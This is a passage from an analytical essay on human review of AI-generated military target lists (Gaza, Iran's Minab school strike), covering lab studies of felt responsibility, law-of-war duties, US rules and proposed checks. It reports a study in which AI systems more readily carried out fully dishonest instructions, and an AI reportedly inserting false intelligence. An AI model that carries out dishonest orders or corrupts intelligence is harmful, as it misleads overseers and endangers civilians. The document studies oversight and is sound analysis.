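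A machine can also help people avoid false positives. In *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), people searched images for armed individuals, with or without an object-detection program. With the program, both the more and the less perceptive searchers wrongly marked fewer unarmed people as targets. The result supports the armed forces' claim that software can make judgment more accurate. But these searchers, like the cadets, had the decisive evidence in front of them. A person can see a weapon in a picture, but usually can't see whether someone belongs to an armed group.

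### How close the laboratory comes to a targeting cell

None of these experiments involved officers working through real target files. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task "bears no resemblance to real-world military threat-detection procedures", and the task with alien patients was even less like the work of a targeting cell. Even the cadets were looking at pictures of aircraft in a survey that took a median of 12 minutes and earned them a little course credit.

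Some of the differences suggest that a targeting cell would do better. Its analysts are trained, may know the area and can telephone a colleague. Several people may check the same target. Unless they are frightened or angry, reviewers who know that a family could die also have more reason to concentrate than volunteers playing a game.

Others suggest that it would do worse. The machine was wrong about half the time in the aircraft studies, so participants saw many errors, whereas a reviewer with a fairly accurate system may see a hundred good suggestions for every few bad ones. He may also work for months under superiors who demand more targets. And most participants formed an opinion before they heard the machine's advice, whereas a reviewer usually starts from the suggestion. Forming an opinion first helps protect people from simply adopting the advice.

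The percentages therefore don't show how many errors reviewers caught in Gaza or Iran. The experiments are better evidence about what makes a short check succeed or fail, because several varied one condition and held the rest constant. But they rarely reproduce the task of reviewing a person's file, where the evidence is scattered and people may disagree about who counts as a fighter.

Laboratory researchers also know the right answer and can tell participants when they are wrong. Officers may learn that they rejected a real fighter if he later attacks someone, but they seldom learn that they approved a civilian. With this feedback, a reviewer could become more confident and readier to approve targets without getting better at spotting people wrongly listed.

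## Whether fast approval makes people feel less responsible

A moral buffer concerns what the reviewer feels, so counting missed errors cannot test for one. Researchers have to ask people about their felt responsibility, meaning how far they experience an outcome as their own doing, or measure it indirectly.

### Feeling, being and being held responsible

A reviewer is responsible for a death to the extent that he knew, or should have known, what he was doing and could have done otherwise. Other people hold him responsible when they blame or punish him. How responsible he feels can differ from both. For example, an officer who signs 200 pages without reading them may bear a good deal of responsibility but feel none, and may never be blamed or punished.

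People are sometimes right to feel less responsible. Suppose a superior allows a reviewer 20 seconds per name and punishes delay. The reviewer has a better excuse than a colleague who can take all day, and he is right to think the superior bears much of the responsibility. It would be more troubling if he felt less responsible merely because a program, rather than a person, had supplied the name, when he had the same file, time and power to refuse. The superior's responsibility doesn't automatically reduce his own, either. If two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile, each can be fully responsible for the launch.

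*In the loop, out of sync* describes two experiments on how outsiders assign responsibility. The 780 participants read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They held the nurse about equally responsible whether she had to authorise the system's decisions or only monitored them and could step in. They held her much less responsible if she had no control once the system was running. In the second experiment, faults in how the hospital had designed and set up the system changed how responsible participants held its IT staff and board, but not the nurse.

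If people judge targeting officers the same way, a reviewer who leaves the decision to a program will still get the blame. He might check carefully because he fears that blame, even if he doesn't feel responsible.

### What the officers' remarks point to

B. told +972 Magazine that everyone there, including him, had lost people on 7 October, and then said that the machine "did it coldly", which "made it easier". In that context, the remark points to the impersonal score, and to grief or revenge, rather than to speed. He might have meant that the decision no longer felt like his, which would be a moral buffer. Or he might have meant that he no longer had to wonder whether he or a colleague was choosing a man out of anger. In that case he felt more justified, which is different from feeling less responsible. A surgeon who trusts the evidence for an operation can be calm about it and still feel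 responsible for the result.

C., the officer who said that the targets "never end", was talking about volume, since he added that another 36,000 were waiting. He said he had stopped caring when an attack was cancelled, but he did not say how he felt about the people the army killed. An officer who does not mind a cancelled attack loses little by dropping a doubtful target, so a long queue might even save a few people.

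B. also said that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This comes closest to an admission of low felt responsibility, because someone who believes he adds nothing to an outcome has little reason to feel responsible for it. The remark reflects the short check and the orders that permitted it. By then he only had to confirm that the target was male, so it was also a fairly accurate description of the job. B. could have meant it as an excuse, or as a confession that he had done nothing to protect the innocent men on the list.

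One source said that "statistically it's fine" to act on an uncertain identification, which fits the critics' argument better. Officers who think this way can accept a wrongful death as part of an average, without anyone feeling that they decided to kill that person. But the source cited the scale of the work and the protocol as reasons, so the score was not the only influence.

In December 2023 the army bombed a Hamas battalion commander, knowing that this would kill over 100 civilians. B. said that this was psychologically unusual for him and crossed "some red line". In the first week of the war, the limit for a strike on a junior suspect was 15 civilian deaths, so seven such strikes could kill 105 civilians. B. mentions no red line when he describes that week, only a "dissonance" between his colleagues' frustration that the army was not attacking enough and the thousand more Gazans dead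 by the end of the day. Perhaps approving deaths in small batches spared him the stronger reaction. But people may react more strongly to one large loss of life than to many small ones, with or without software.

Revenge is a rival explanation. Two of the officers, A. and D., used the word to describe the mood or the policy, and B. called the early atmosphere vindictive. Someone who wants revenge usually wants to be responsible for the death, whereas a moral buffer makes him feel less responsible. According to the London Review of Books article *Kill Lists*, soldiers celebrated strikes even when women and children died, which is hard to explain if they felt they had played no part. David (not his real name), a reservist whose unit drew up target lists, said in the same article that some colleagues were shocked by talk of hundreds of civilian deaths but "compartmentalise their moral feelings",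 while others didn't care. Cummings used the word compartmentalisation for something that a tool encourages, but David did not say that software had caused it.

All of these people chose to speak, and did so months after the events, which could bias their accounts in either direction. Officers who feel guilty may be more willing to talk to journalists, in which case the reports leave out many who felt little guilt. Others may prefer to remember themselves as having had little control, because that makes them look less guilty. Anonymity probably made them franker, but it prevents anyone from questioning them again. Most importantly, none of them compared how he felt with how he would have felt approving a list compiled by people at the same pace in the same war.

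### Four seconds or fifteen

In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy play drone operators. The participants read scenarios describing the enemies present and the risks to allies, civilians and infrastructure, then decided whether to attack. They had 15 seconds to decide in half of the blocks and four seconds in the rest. In some trials, after they had read the scenario, an AI recommended what to do. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for their decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

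| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| With AI advice, without it | 69.1, 75.2 | 6.1 |
| Four seconds, 15 seconds | 70.8, 73.3 | 2.4 |
| Morally difficult scenarios only: four seconds, 15 seconds | 70.3, 73.8 | 3.5 |

Both the AI and the shorter time lowered felt responsibility, as the critics would predict. The differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but they were small. On a 200-point scale, the shorter time lowered ratings by about 1 per cent of the range and the AI by about 3 per cent. Even the hurried participants gave ratings well towards the "fully responsible" end.

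Salatino and colleagues report no sign that haste reduced people's sense of responsibility more when an AI gave advice, so the effect may have little to do with machines. Part of it may be a reasonable response to a time limit that someone else imposed. They report that the type of scenario changed how often participants attacked, but not that the AI or the time limit did. Participants attacked in 96 per cent of cases when an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent when it clearly wasn't, and 60 per cent when the choice was morally difficult. The experiment therefore supports the claim that hurried people feel less responsible, but not that they then kill more readily.

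The study is also small. The published statistics imply that the analysis of responsibility covered 34 people and the analysis of attacks only 28, and the paper doesn't explain why. Another team should repeat the study with more people before anyone relies on a difference of two or three points.

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), the same group varied the advice instead of the time. Cadets worked without an AI, with an aggressive one and with a cautious one. The advice influenced their choices in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. The result for the cautious AI suggests that people may also shift some of the responsibility for holding back onto a machine.

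### The feeling of having caused something

People may give ratings that make them look good, so these researchers also measure the sense of agency indirectly. This is the feeling of causing a change in the world through one's own voluntary action. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* that the time between an act and its result seems shorter to people when they act voluntarily than when they are passive. Participants therefore estimate the interval, and a shorter estimate indicates a stronger sense of agency.

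In the 2025 experiment with the aggressive and cautious AIs, the indirect measure indicated a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult cases, while ratings of responsibility fell whenever an AI gave advice. These findings concern different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other. But they are a reason to treat agency and felt responsibility separately, since a person can be well aware of having pressed the button and still think the machine made the decision.

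Emilie Caspar, who worked on these experiments, has also studied agency under orders. In a 2016 experiment that involved no AI, she and her colleagues found that the interval seemed longer to people when an experimenter ordered them to hurt someone than when they chose to do so. If the same happens in a targeting cell, a reviewer whose superiors demand more targets may feel less agency even when his colleagues compiled the list by hand. Researchers would have to vary the orders and the source of the list separately to find out how much the software adds.

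*Robots in the moral loop* compares a machine with a human source, though it measures choices rather than feelings. For three months, 41 American cadets worked with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then chose among five ways to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war, from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, even if more civilians died. Twenty of the cadets with the robot changed their answer, as did ten of those with the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original choice.

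The robot therefore had about as much influence as the person, which counts against the idea that people defer to machines in particular. But the human group had only 21 cadets, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. Some cadets clearly expected to feel responsible for their choice. One rejected an option that killed only civilians because it "would make me a monster". The study did not vary how long the cadets had to decide or how many decisions they made.

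### When people hand over the task

Experiments on money and cheating provide more evidence on whether people behave worse when they act through a machine. A 2025 study in Nature by Nils Köbis and colleagues, announced in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, found that people asked AI systems to behave dishonestly, and that the systems were often more likely than humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* reports that the study comprised 13 experiments with over 8,000 people. Participants cheated significantly more when they could delegate the task to an AI, and more readily the less they had to explain to it; some only had to state a goal.

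The person who states a goal is more like a commander who demands another hundred targets than a reviewer who receives the suggestions. If the finding carries over to war, the moral buffer may be strongest among the people who set the threshold and the daily number of targets, and who may never see a target's name. Alon, an intelligence analyst who returned to his old base after the October attack, told the London Review of Books that the simplest thing for the army was to say "OK, we let the machines do it". But he was guessing at his superiors' state of mind. He also said that they wanted to bomb as much as possible, and if so, they had little need for a moral buffer.

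In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, people giving money to someone else could involve an AI in the transfer. Those who did so gave less, and people who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Because participants chose whether to use the AI, some who used it may already have meant to give less. Surprisingly, people who cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI than selfish people were. This makes sense if the AI eases guilt, because selfish people have less guilt to ease. A moral buffer in targeting might therefore most affect conscientious officers, who would otherwise be the most likely to refuse to approve a target.

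Cheating for money is very different from approving a strike, however. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* reports that, in a military task, image-recognition AI did not significantly affect whether people chose to shoot when the situation was straightforward and they trusted their own eyes.

### Guilt, refusal and delay

Some intelligence staff have felt responsible enough to refuse further service. In September 2014, after a war in Gaza that killed more than 2,250 people, 43 veterans of Unit 8200 wrote in a public letter that they could not continue "in good conscience". They objected to the common belief that intelligence work involves no moral dilemmas. David and 41 other reservists signed a letter in 2024 calling for a deal to free the hostages. It did not mention the civilians killed in Gaza, although David privately called the mass bombing depraved.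 A public statement can therefore hide guilt, and B.'s stated concern for Israelis may do so too.

These refusals show that working at a distance does not always remove people's sense of responsibility. They don't show how most people in such units feel, since Unit 8200 alone has several thousand members. Avi, who helped organise the 2014 letter, thinks that technology always makes people feel "disconnected from violence". He was commenting on reports about AI-generated lists, not on work he had done with them. Still, his case suggests that a person can notice a buffer and overcome it.

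Drone crews are another common counterexample. Some have described moral injury, which is lasting distress after doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that one believes is wrong. Their distress is good evidence that killing through a screen can still trouble people, which counts against the idea that distance alone creates a moral buffer. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that short reviews create one, because a crew may watch a man for hours or days, see his children and then see the missile hit, whereas B. listened to a voice for 20 seconds. Critics could argue that the crews feel guilty because they had so long to look at the people they killed.

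Critics can also reply that distress comes later, after the buffer has already made people feel less responsible for approving a target. They could cite the officer who added about 1,200 people to the tracking system. The decision "made sense" to him at the time, and he came to regard it as serious and as his own too late to help anyone on the list.

But David may have changed his mind because he had since learned how many civilians had died and heard the army condemned for it. An officer who had compiled the same list by hand might have changed his mind for the same reasons. Distress felt after the fact can also affect later decisions. David found the death toll increasingly hard to accept and then refused to serve again in the war, though the army may have replaced him with someone less troubled by the deaths.

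### The missing experiment

Researchers have recently begun to treat this as a separate question. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, a 2026 editorial, lists a shift of responsibility among the risks of working with autonomous systems and calls for more study. None of the experiments above varied volume. Salatino and colleagues varied time, but their participants had no file to review and no planted errors to find.

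A better experiment would give trained officers 40 invented files each, four of which contained evidence that the person was not a fighter. The researchers would randomly vary three things:

- the time limit, either 20 seconds or five minutes per file
- the queue on the screen, either 40 people or 4,000
- whether the confidence score is visible

Everyone would review 40 files, so a longer queue would add no work and could affect the officers only because they knew more names were waiting. The three choices make eight groups. With 50 officers in each, the researchers could compare 200 people with a short limit against 200 with a long one, and do the same for the queue and the score. They would then have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference in felt responsibility of just over a quarter of a standard deviation. They would need more people to find out whether, say, a long queue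 matters only when time is short. Further groups should review the same files but be told that human analysts had compiled the list, to show whether the software matters at all.

Planted errors only test whether reviewers notice factual errors. The researchers should therefore add some files that are accurate but troubling, such as one on a clerk who counts as a fighter under the orders, or one on a junior fighter at home with ten relatives. The rules of the exercise would permit these attacks but not require them. A reviewer who refuses to approve one hasn't found an error, so his refusal is a better sign that he felt responsible for the decision.

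The researchers would count refusals of the wrong, sound and troubling files separately. They would ask how responsible the officers felt immediately afterwards and again a month later, and would ask separately how much blame they expected. The main possible results would have quite different meanings:

| Result of shorter reviews | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Officers miss more errors but feel as responsible as before | Haste weakens checking, without a moral buffer |
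| Officers feel less responsible but refuse as often | There is a buffer, but it doesn't affect who gets approved |
| Officers feel less responsible and refuse fewer troubling targets | The critics may be right |
| Either of the last two, equally with a list made by people | The procedure creates the buffer, not the software |

Even the third result would not show whether the lower felt responsibility caused the extra approvals, because haste could cause both. To test this, the researchers could have some of the hurried officers write one sentence before each approval, beginning "I am having this man killed because". Others would write a sentence of the same length about the weather, so that both groups spent the same time writing. No superior would read the sentences, so that fear of blame would not affect the comparison. If the first group felt more responsible and refused more of the troubling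 targets, the critics would have good evidence that felt responsibility can save lives even when reviews are short.

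## What the law asks of a reviewer, and the rule changes made and proposed

No treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing a target. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call the attack off if it turns out not to be. Under Article 50, they must treat a person as a civilian if they doubt whether the person is one. Article 52 has a similar presumption for buildings that normally serve civilians, such as houses and schools.

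More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Britain and nearly all other members of NATO. The United States, Israel and Iran have not. But the United States and Israel accept that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires feasible precautions. In its 2015 law of war manual, the Pentagon denied that customary law also includes a presumption of civilian status. It revised the manual in July 2023 to instruct commanders to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006, in a case about targeted killings, that the army needs thoroughly verified information before it attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities, and must verify carefully if it is in doubt.

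"Feasible" is open to wide interpretation. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. It also said that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and doesn't override the commander's duty to protect his troops. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a British commander also hears from a policy adviser, who asks whether a lawful strike would be wise.

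A fixed minimum review time would fit badly with this standard. Ten minutes would be too long for a launcher about to fire at a city and far too short for the depot that Vreeland studied for months. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but places no explicit limits on where they may use AI in reaching them.

### Twenty seconds and an unopened file

Suppose a reviewer sees a man's name with a score of 90, confirms that he is male and approves him as a target within 20 seconds. The reviewer could have opened a file with a note that the man gave his phone to his brother a month ago. The man sleeps in the same house every night, so the army could attack tomorrow or next week.

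Opening the file was clearly possible, so the army would have to argue that military considerations made it impracticable. If reading a file takes five minutes, nine reviewers could read 1,000 files in a ten-hour day. One reviewer spending 20 seconds on each name could finish in under six hours, so the extra check requires about eight more people for a day. In the invented example with 100 wrong names in 1,000, careful review cut wrong approvals from 90 to 30. An army with thousands of intelligence staff would struggle to explain why it couldn't spare eight of them for a day to save 60 wrongly listed people.

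The army could answer that the same analysts were watching for rocket attacks, and that the law doesn't require it to neglect its own civilians. That would be a good answer on some days, but a much weaker one if the practice continues for weeks, or if the army assigns extra staff to finding more targets and none to checking them.

The presumption of civilian status is harder to apply. If one name in ten is wrong, every name is in some doubt, and an army that had to treat any doubt as decisive could hardly attack anyone. The treaty gives no percentage at which doubt begins. But the reviewer can't sensibly avoid doubt by leaving the file closed, since his duty to verify comes first. If the file contains only the score, he can't settle the doubt about this particular man, and the presumption becomes the stronger objection to approving him.

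A wrong approval doesn't by itself prove a violation, because legal responsibility depends on what people knew or should have found out at the time. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. The reviewer could cite a test in which the program was right nine times in ten, but that would help him only if the test had measured the right thing, which the Israeli army's reported check of Hamas affiliation did not.

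The superior who imposed the 20-second limit also planned the attack, so the duty to verify applies to him too. He may be more at fault than the reviewer, since he could have assigned more people or waited.

### What the American rules cover

The best-known American rule on military AI is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It governs the development and fielding of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, as ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) explains. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive can cover a targeting aid built into a weapon, such as software that points out possible targets to a gunner. It largely does not cover a separate platform like the Maven Smart System, which suggests targets for many different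 weapons.

Bringing Maven under the directive would not guarantee a longer review. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it mainly concerns how engineers design and test a weapon. A screen with a working reject button could meet a design rule even if superiors gave its user only 20 seconds to review a target.

The rules on targeting are in the joint doctrine. The latest public edition is from 2018, but the Pentagon revised the doctrine in 2024 and again, without announcement, in April 2026. Bloomberg saw the new text and described it in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, published in The Straits Times. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. It adds that fast wars and adversaries' progress may require fully autonomous systems.

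This is a forecast and doesn't order anyone to use such systems today. The same document warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, makes commanders responsible for following the law, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. Still, replacing approval with monitoring would put a hurried reviewer in the position of the Patriot crews, for whom doing nothing meant the attack went ahead.

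In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Under the memorandum, agencies must adopt AI faster and make sure that it is reliable and controllable. The section on accountability covers censorship, ideological bias and surveillance, but not how officers should check a suggested target. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that he was worried a rapid update could shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment.

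The memorandum is dated 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. Nearly two weeks after the deadline, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still cited the 2023 version of the directive. There was no public sign of an update by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The content of any new version is unknown, including whether it covers target-recommendation systems.

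### Fewer people to ask about civilians

A reviewer who has only a few minutes may still be able to ask a specialist whether a building is a school. But the United States has cut Central Command's civilian-harm team, which does that work, from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school in Minab before the strike, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. If one person had to check 1,000 targets in a ten-hour day, they would have 36 seconds for each. Ten people would have six minutes per target, or longer if they concentrated on the riskiest ones. The old team would have had a chance to review the school, though it might still have missed it.

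The administration has also tried to close the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which develops training and doctrine for reducing civilian deaths. An official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* said Congress would have to repeal the law behind the centre to close it. Congress can keep the centre open more easily than it can make the Pentagon staff it.

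The Pentagon also has few staff to explain its guidelines on responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in October 2026 that only three of ten authorised posts had been filled by February. It also surveyed officials on ten of the more than 300 AI projects in development. Three of those officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KIOS's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring in the field, an army can't know whether a program that worked well in one country is marking the wrong people in another.

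### What Congress is considering

On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a hearing in Congress warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that cannot pass or amend bills, held the hearing. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon, so no one there could be required to say how long American officers spend on a target.

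The same month, Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to have unrestricted access to information about reported AI failures, including the role of a targeting platform in Minab. They also cited an interdiction that the military aborted after an AI reportedly put false information into an intelligence product, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Someone apparently caught that error in time, and it would be useful to know how.

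The annual defence bill could change the rules more directly. Section 1524 of the House version would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* lists target development among the examples, so the directive would then cover systems like Maven. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called the extension a "big change".

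The Senate version goes further in some respects. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that its section 1647 covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. The section would require realistic testing, a record of failures, and training in how to question or override the software. It would also require commanders and operators to have "ultimate human responsibility", which includes the ability to supervise or stop the use of force and to understand the situation in which the weapon operates. Someone with 20 seconds can stop an attack by rejecting a name but can hardly understand the situation, so a court or inspector could read the clause as requiring more time. The Pentagon could equally conclude that a training course satisfies it.

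Neither version limits the pace of targeting or sets a review time. Just Security says the separate Senate bills behind these provisions do not specify how much time, information and independence an operator needs. In October, it was still uncertain which provisions would be in the final law. International talks offer even less on this subject because they have concentrated on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 wants states to give specific attention to rules for AI-led targeting systems too.

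### Remedies for hurried or credulous review

A limit on how many targets one person may approve in a day helps reviewers who want to check properly but lack the time. With a limit of 60 targets per ten-hour day, a reviewer would have an average of ten minutes for each, and a force that wanted to approve 1,000 a day would need 17 reviewers. But the Israeli officer B. did only dozens of checks a day, so he might have stayed within the limit while still spending 20 seconds on each. A limit does little to change how a reviewer works if he trusts the program. Commanders could also evade it by letting untrained staff sign or by counting a batch of names as one approval.

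Minimum checks for each type of target would be harder to satisfy without learning something about the target. For a suspected fighter at home, the reviewer might have to find out who carries the phone now, find one source independent of the program, and learn who else is in the house. For a building, he might need a recent image and a search for schools nearby. These checks would take time and would prevent strikes on real fighters for whom no independent source exists. Armies would also probably evade them by weakening or ignoring them. Israel's army reportedly halved the corroboration it required for Lavender's predictions, and some officers then ignored the requirement. Requiring a senior commander to sign any relaxation would at least identify who had decided to check less.

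The Pentagon already has a stricter rule for software. Since September 2026, its programmers have had to treat AI-written code as unverified input, and a person must approve changes that affect safety, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models they used. Under the same principle, a targeting tool's score would never count as the independent source.

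**A second reviewer who has not seen the score** would counter anchoring and deference to the machine. In the example with 1,000 suggestions, a careful reviewer approved 30 wrong targets and 855 right ones. A second, equally careful reviewer who made independent mistakes would reduce these to 9 wrong targets and about 812 right ones. The force would avoid 21 wrongful approvals, but it would need more labour and lose about 43 genuine targets. A commander may find this trade-off unacceptable for tanks in open country but acceptable for family homes. The second reviewer could easily lose his independence by asking his colleague what she thought, or by knowing that everyone on the list has a high score. To prevent this, the army could mix in files of people whom the program did not suggest.

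Planting errors in files tests whether reviewers notice them. If reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably within about 13 percentage points of 70 per cent, which is precise enough to expose rubber-stamping. Adding 50 test files to 1,000 others increases the work by 5 per cent. The test files must describe invented people at invented addresses, and the software must block the files from reaching a pilot, because otherwise the test could kill someone. Outsiders should write the files, since a unit that wants good results can plant obvious errors or warn its staff.

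Requiring **written reasons** would mainly address reviewers' weak sense of responsibility. The reviewer would have to justify each approval in a sentence or two, citing evidence other than the tool's score. At one minute each, writing reasons for 1,000 approvals would take about 17 hours. Nobody has yet shown that writing reasons makes officers refuse more doubtful targets, but the reasons would help investigators reconstruct a mistake. Just Security reports that Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions. Reviewers could evade the requirement by pasting the same sentence into every file or having a language model write it, though investigators could easily find identical sentences.

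Publishing rejection rates would put outside pressure on a force that approves nearly everything. A total released a year later seems unlikely to help the enemy, though armies would object that it would. The more serious problem is that rejection rates are easy to manipulate. A commander can lower the tool's threshold so that the list fills with poor suggestions, then report that his reviewers rejected half of them. It would be better to publish the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, provided that an outside body runs the test.

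### Re-checking old intelligence

These remedies would probably not have saved the school in Minab if everyone had consulted the same outdated record, because even a second reviewer could have used it to write a sensible reason for the attack.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that human reviewers normally recheck planned targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Software can then compare new satellite images with old ones, but it usually does so only when a person has flagged an anomaly. An automatic check would compare images of every site, and a person would then examine the changes. The New Indian Express reports that after Minab, Palantir built tools for Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for facts that would disqualify it. Targeting experts have also suggested automatic checks against public sites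 such as Google Maps. Palantir has a commercial reason to advertise such features, and TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's focus on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington. There are no published results on how many outdated targets the tools find.

The amount of extra work depends on the number of false alarms. If the program flags 50 of 1,000 sites, ten analysts can spend two hours on each flagged site in a ten-hour day. If it flags 500, they have 12 minutes for each and may start to dismiss the warnings. Staff may also treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is current, the kind of reliance officials blamed in Minab. Commanders can also override a warning, as they reportedly did there. A stronger version would remove any target from the list once its intelligence reached a certain age, until a named officer renewed it. If staff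 were too rushed to act, the building would stay off the list and would not be struck.

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, proposes a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. This could stop a force from repeating an error across a whole target list. But the force would lose momentum in the middle of a war, and the Pentagon could delay the pause by taking months to decide whether it had caused the harm. Starting the pause at the first credible report would make it harder to avoid, and limiting it to targets from the same database or of the same type would make it easier for commanders to accept.

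### The objection about tempo

Military officers resist most of these remedies because they take time. David Deptula, a retired American general, doubts that a system designed to protect civilians in counter-insurgency would be much use in a war with China, where the pace and scale would be far greater. Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but fears that rules written for today's software would stay in force after its faults were fixed. He thinks loosening them in time will be the hard part.

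A War on the Rocks article takes a middle position. It argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, for instance by having a second AI make the case against every suggested target. That AI could point out in seconds that a site has a playground. But the article concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and a reviewer might defer to the second AI as readily as to the first.

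The same article's figure of about 86 seconds per decision, for 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, assumes a single reviewer who starts work on the day of the strikes. For fixed targets, the objection is therefore mostly about staff and preparation, and the United States has been cutting some of that staff.

The case against longer checks is stronger for targets that move or are about to fire. A rule could exempt those targets and require the officer to record why each one couldn't wait. But officers under pressure would soon call many other targets urgent. An auditor could check for this by counting how many of the targets labeled urgent were buildings.
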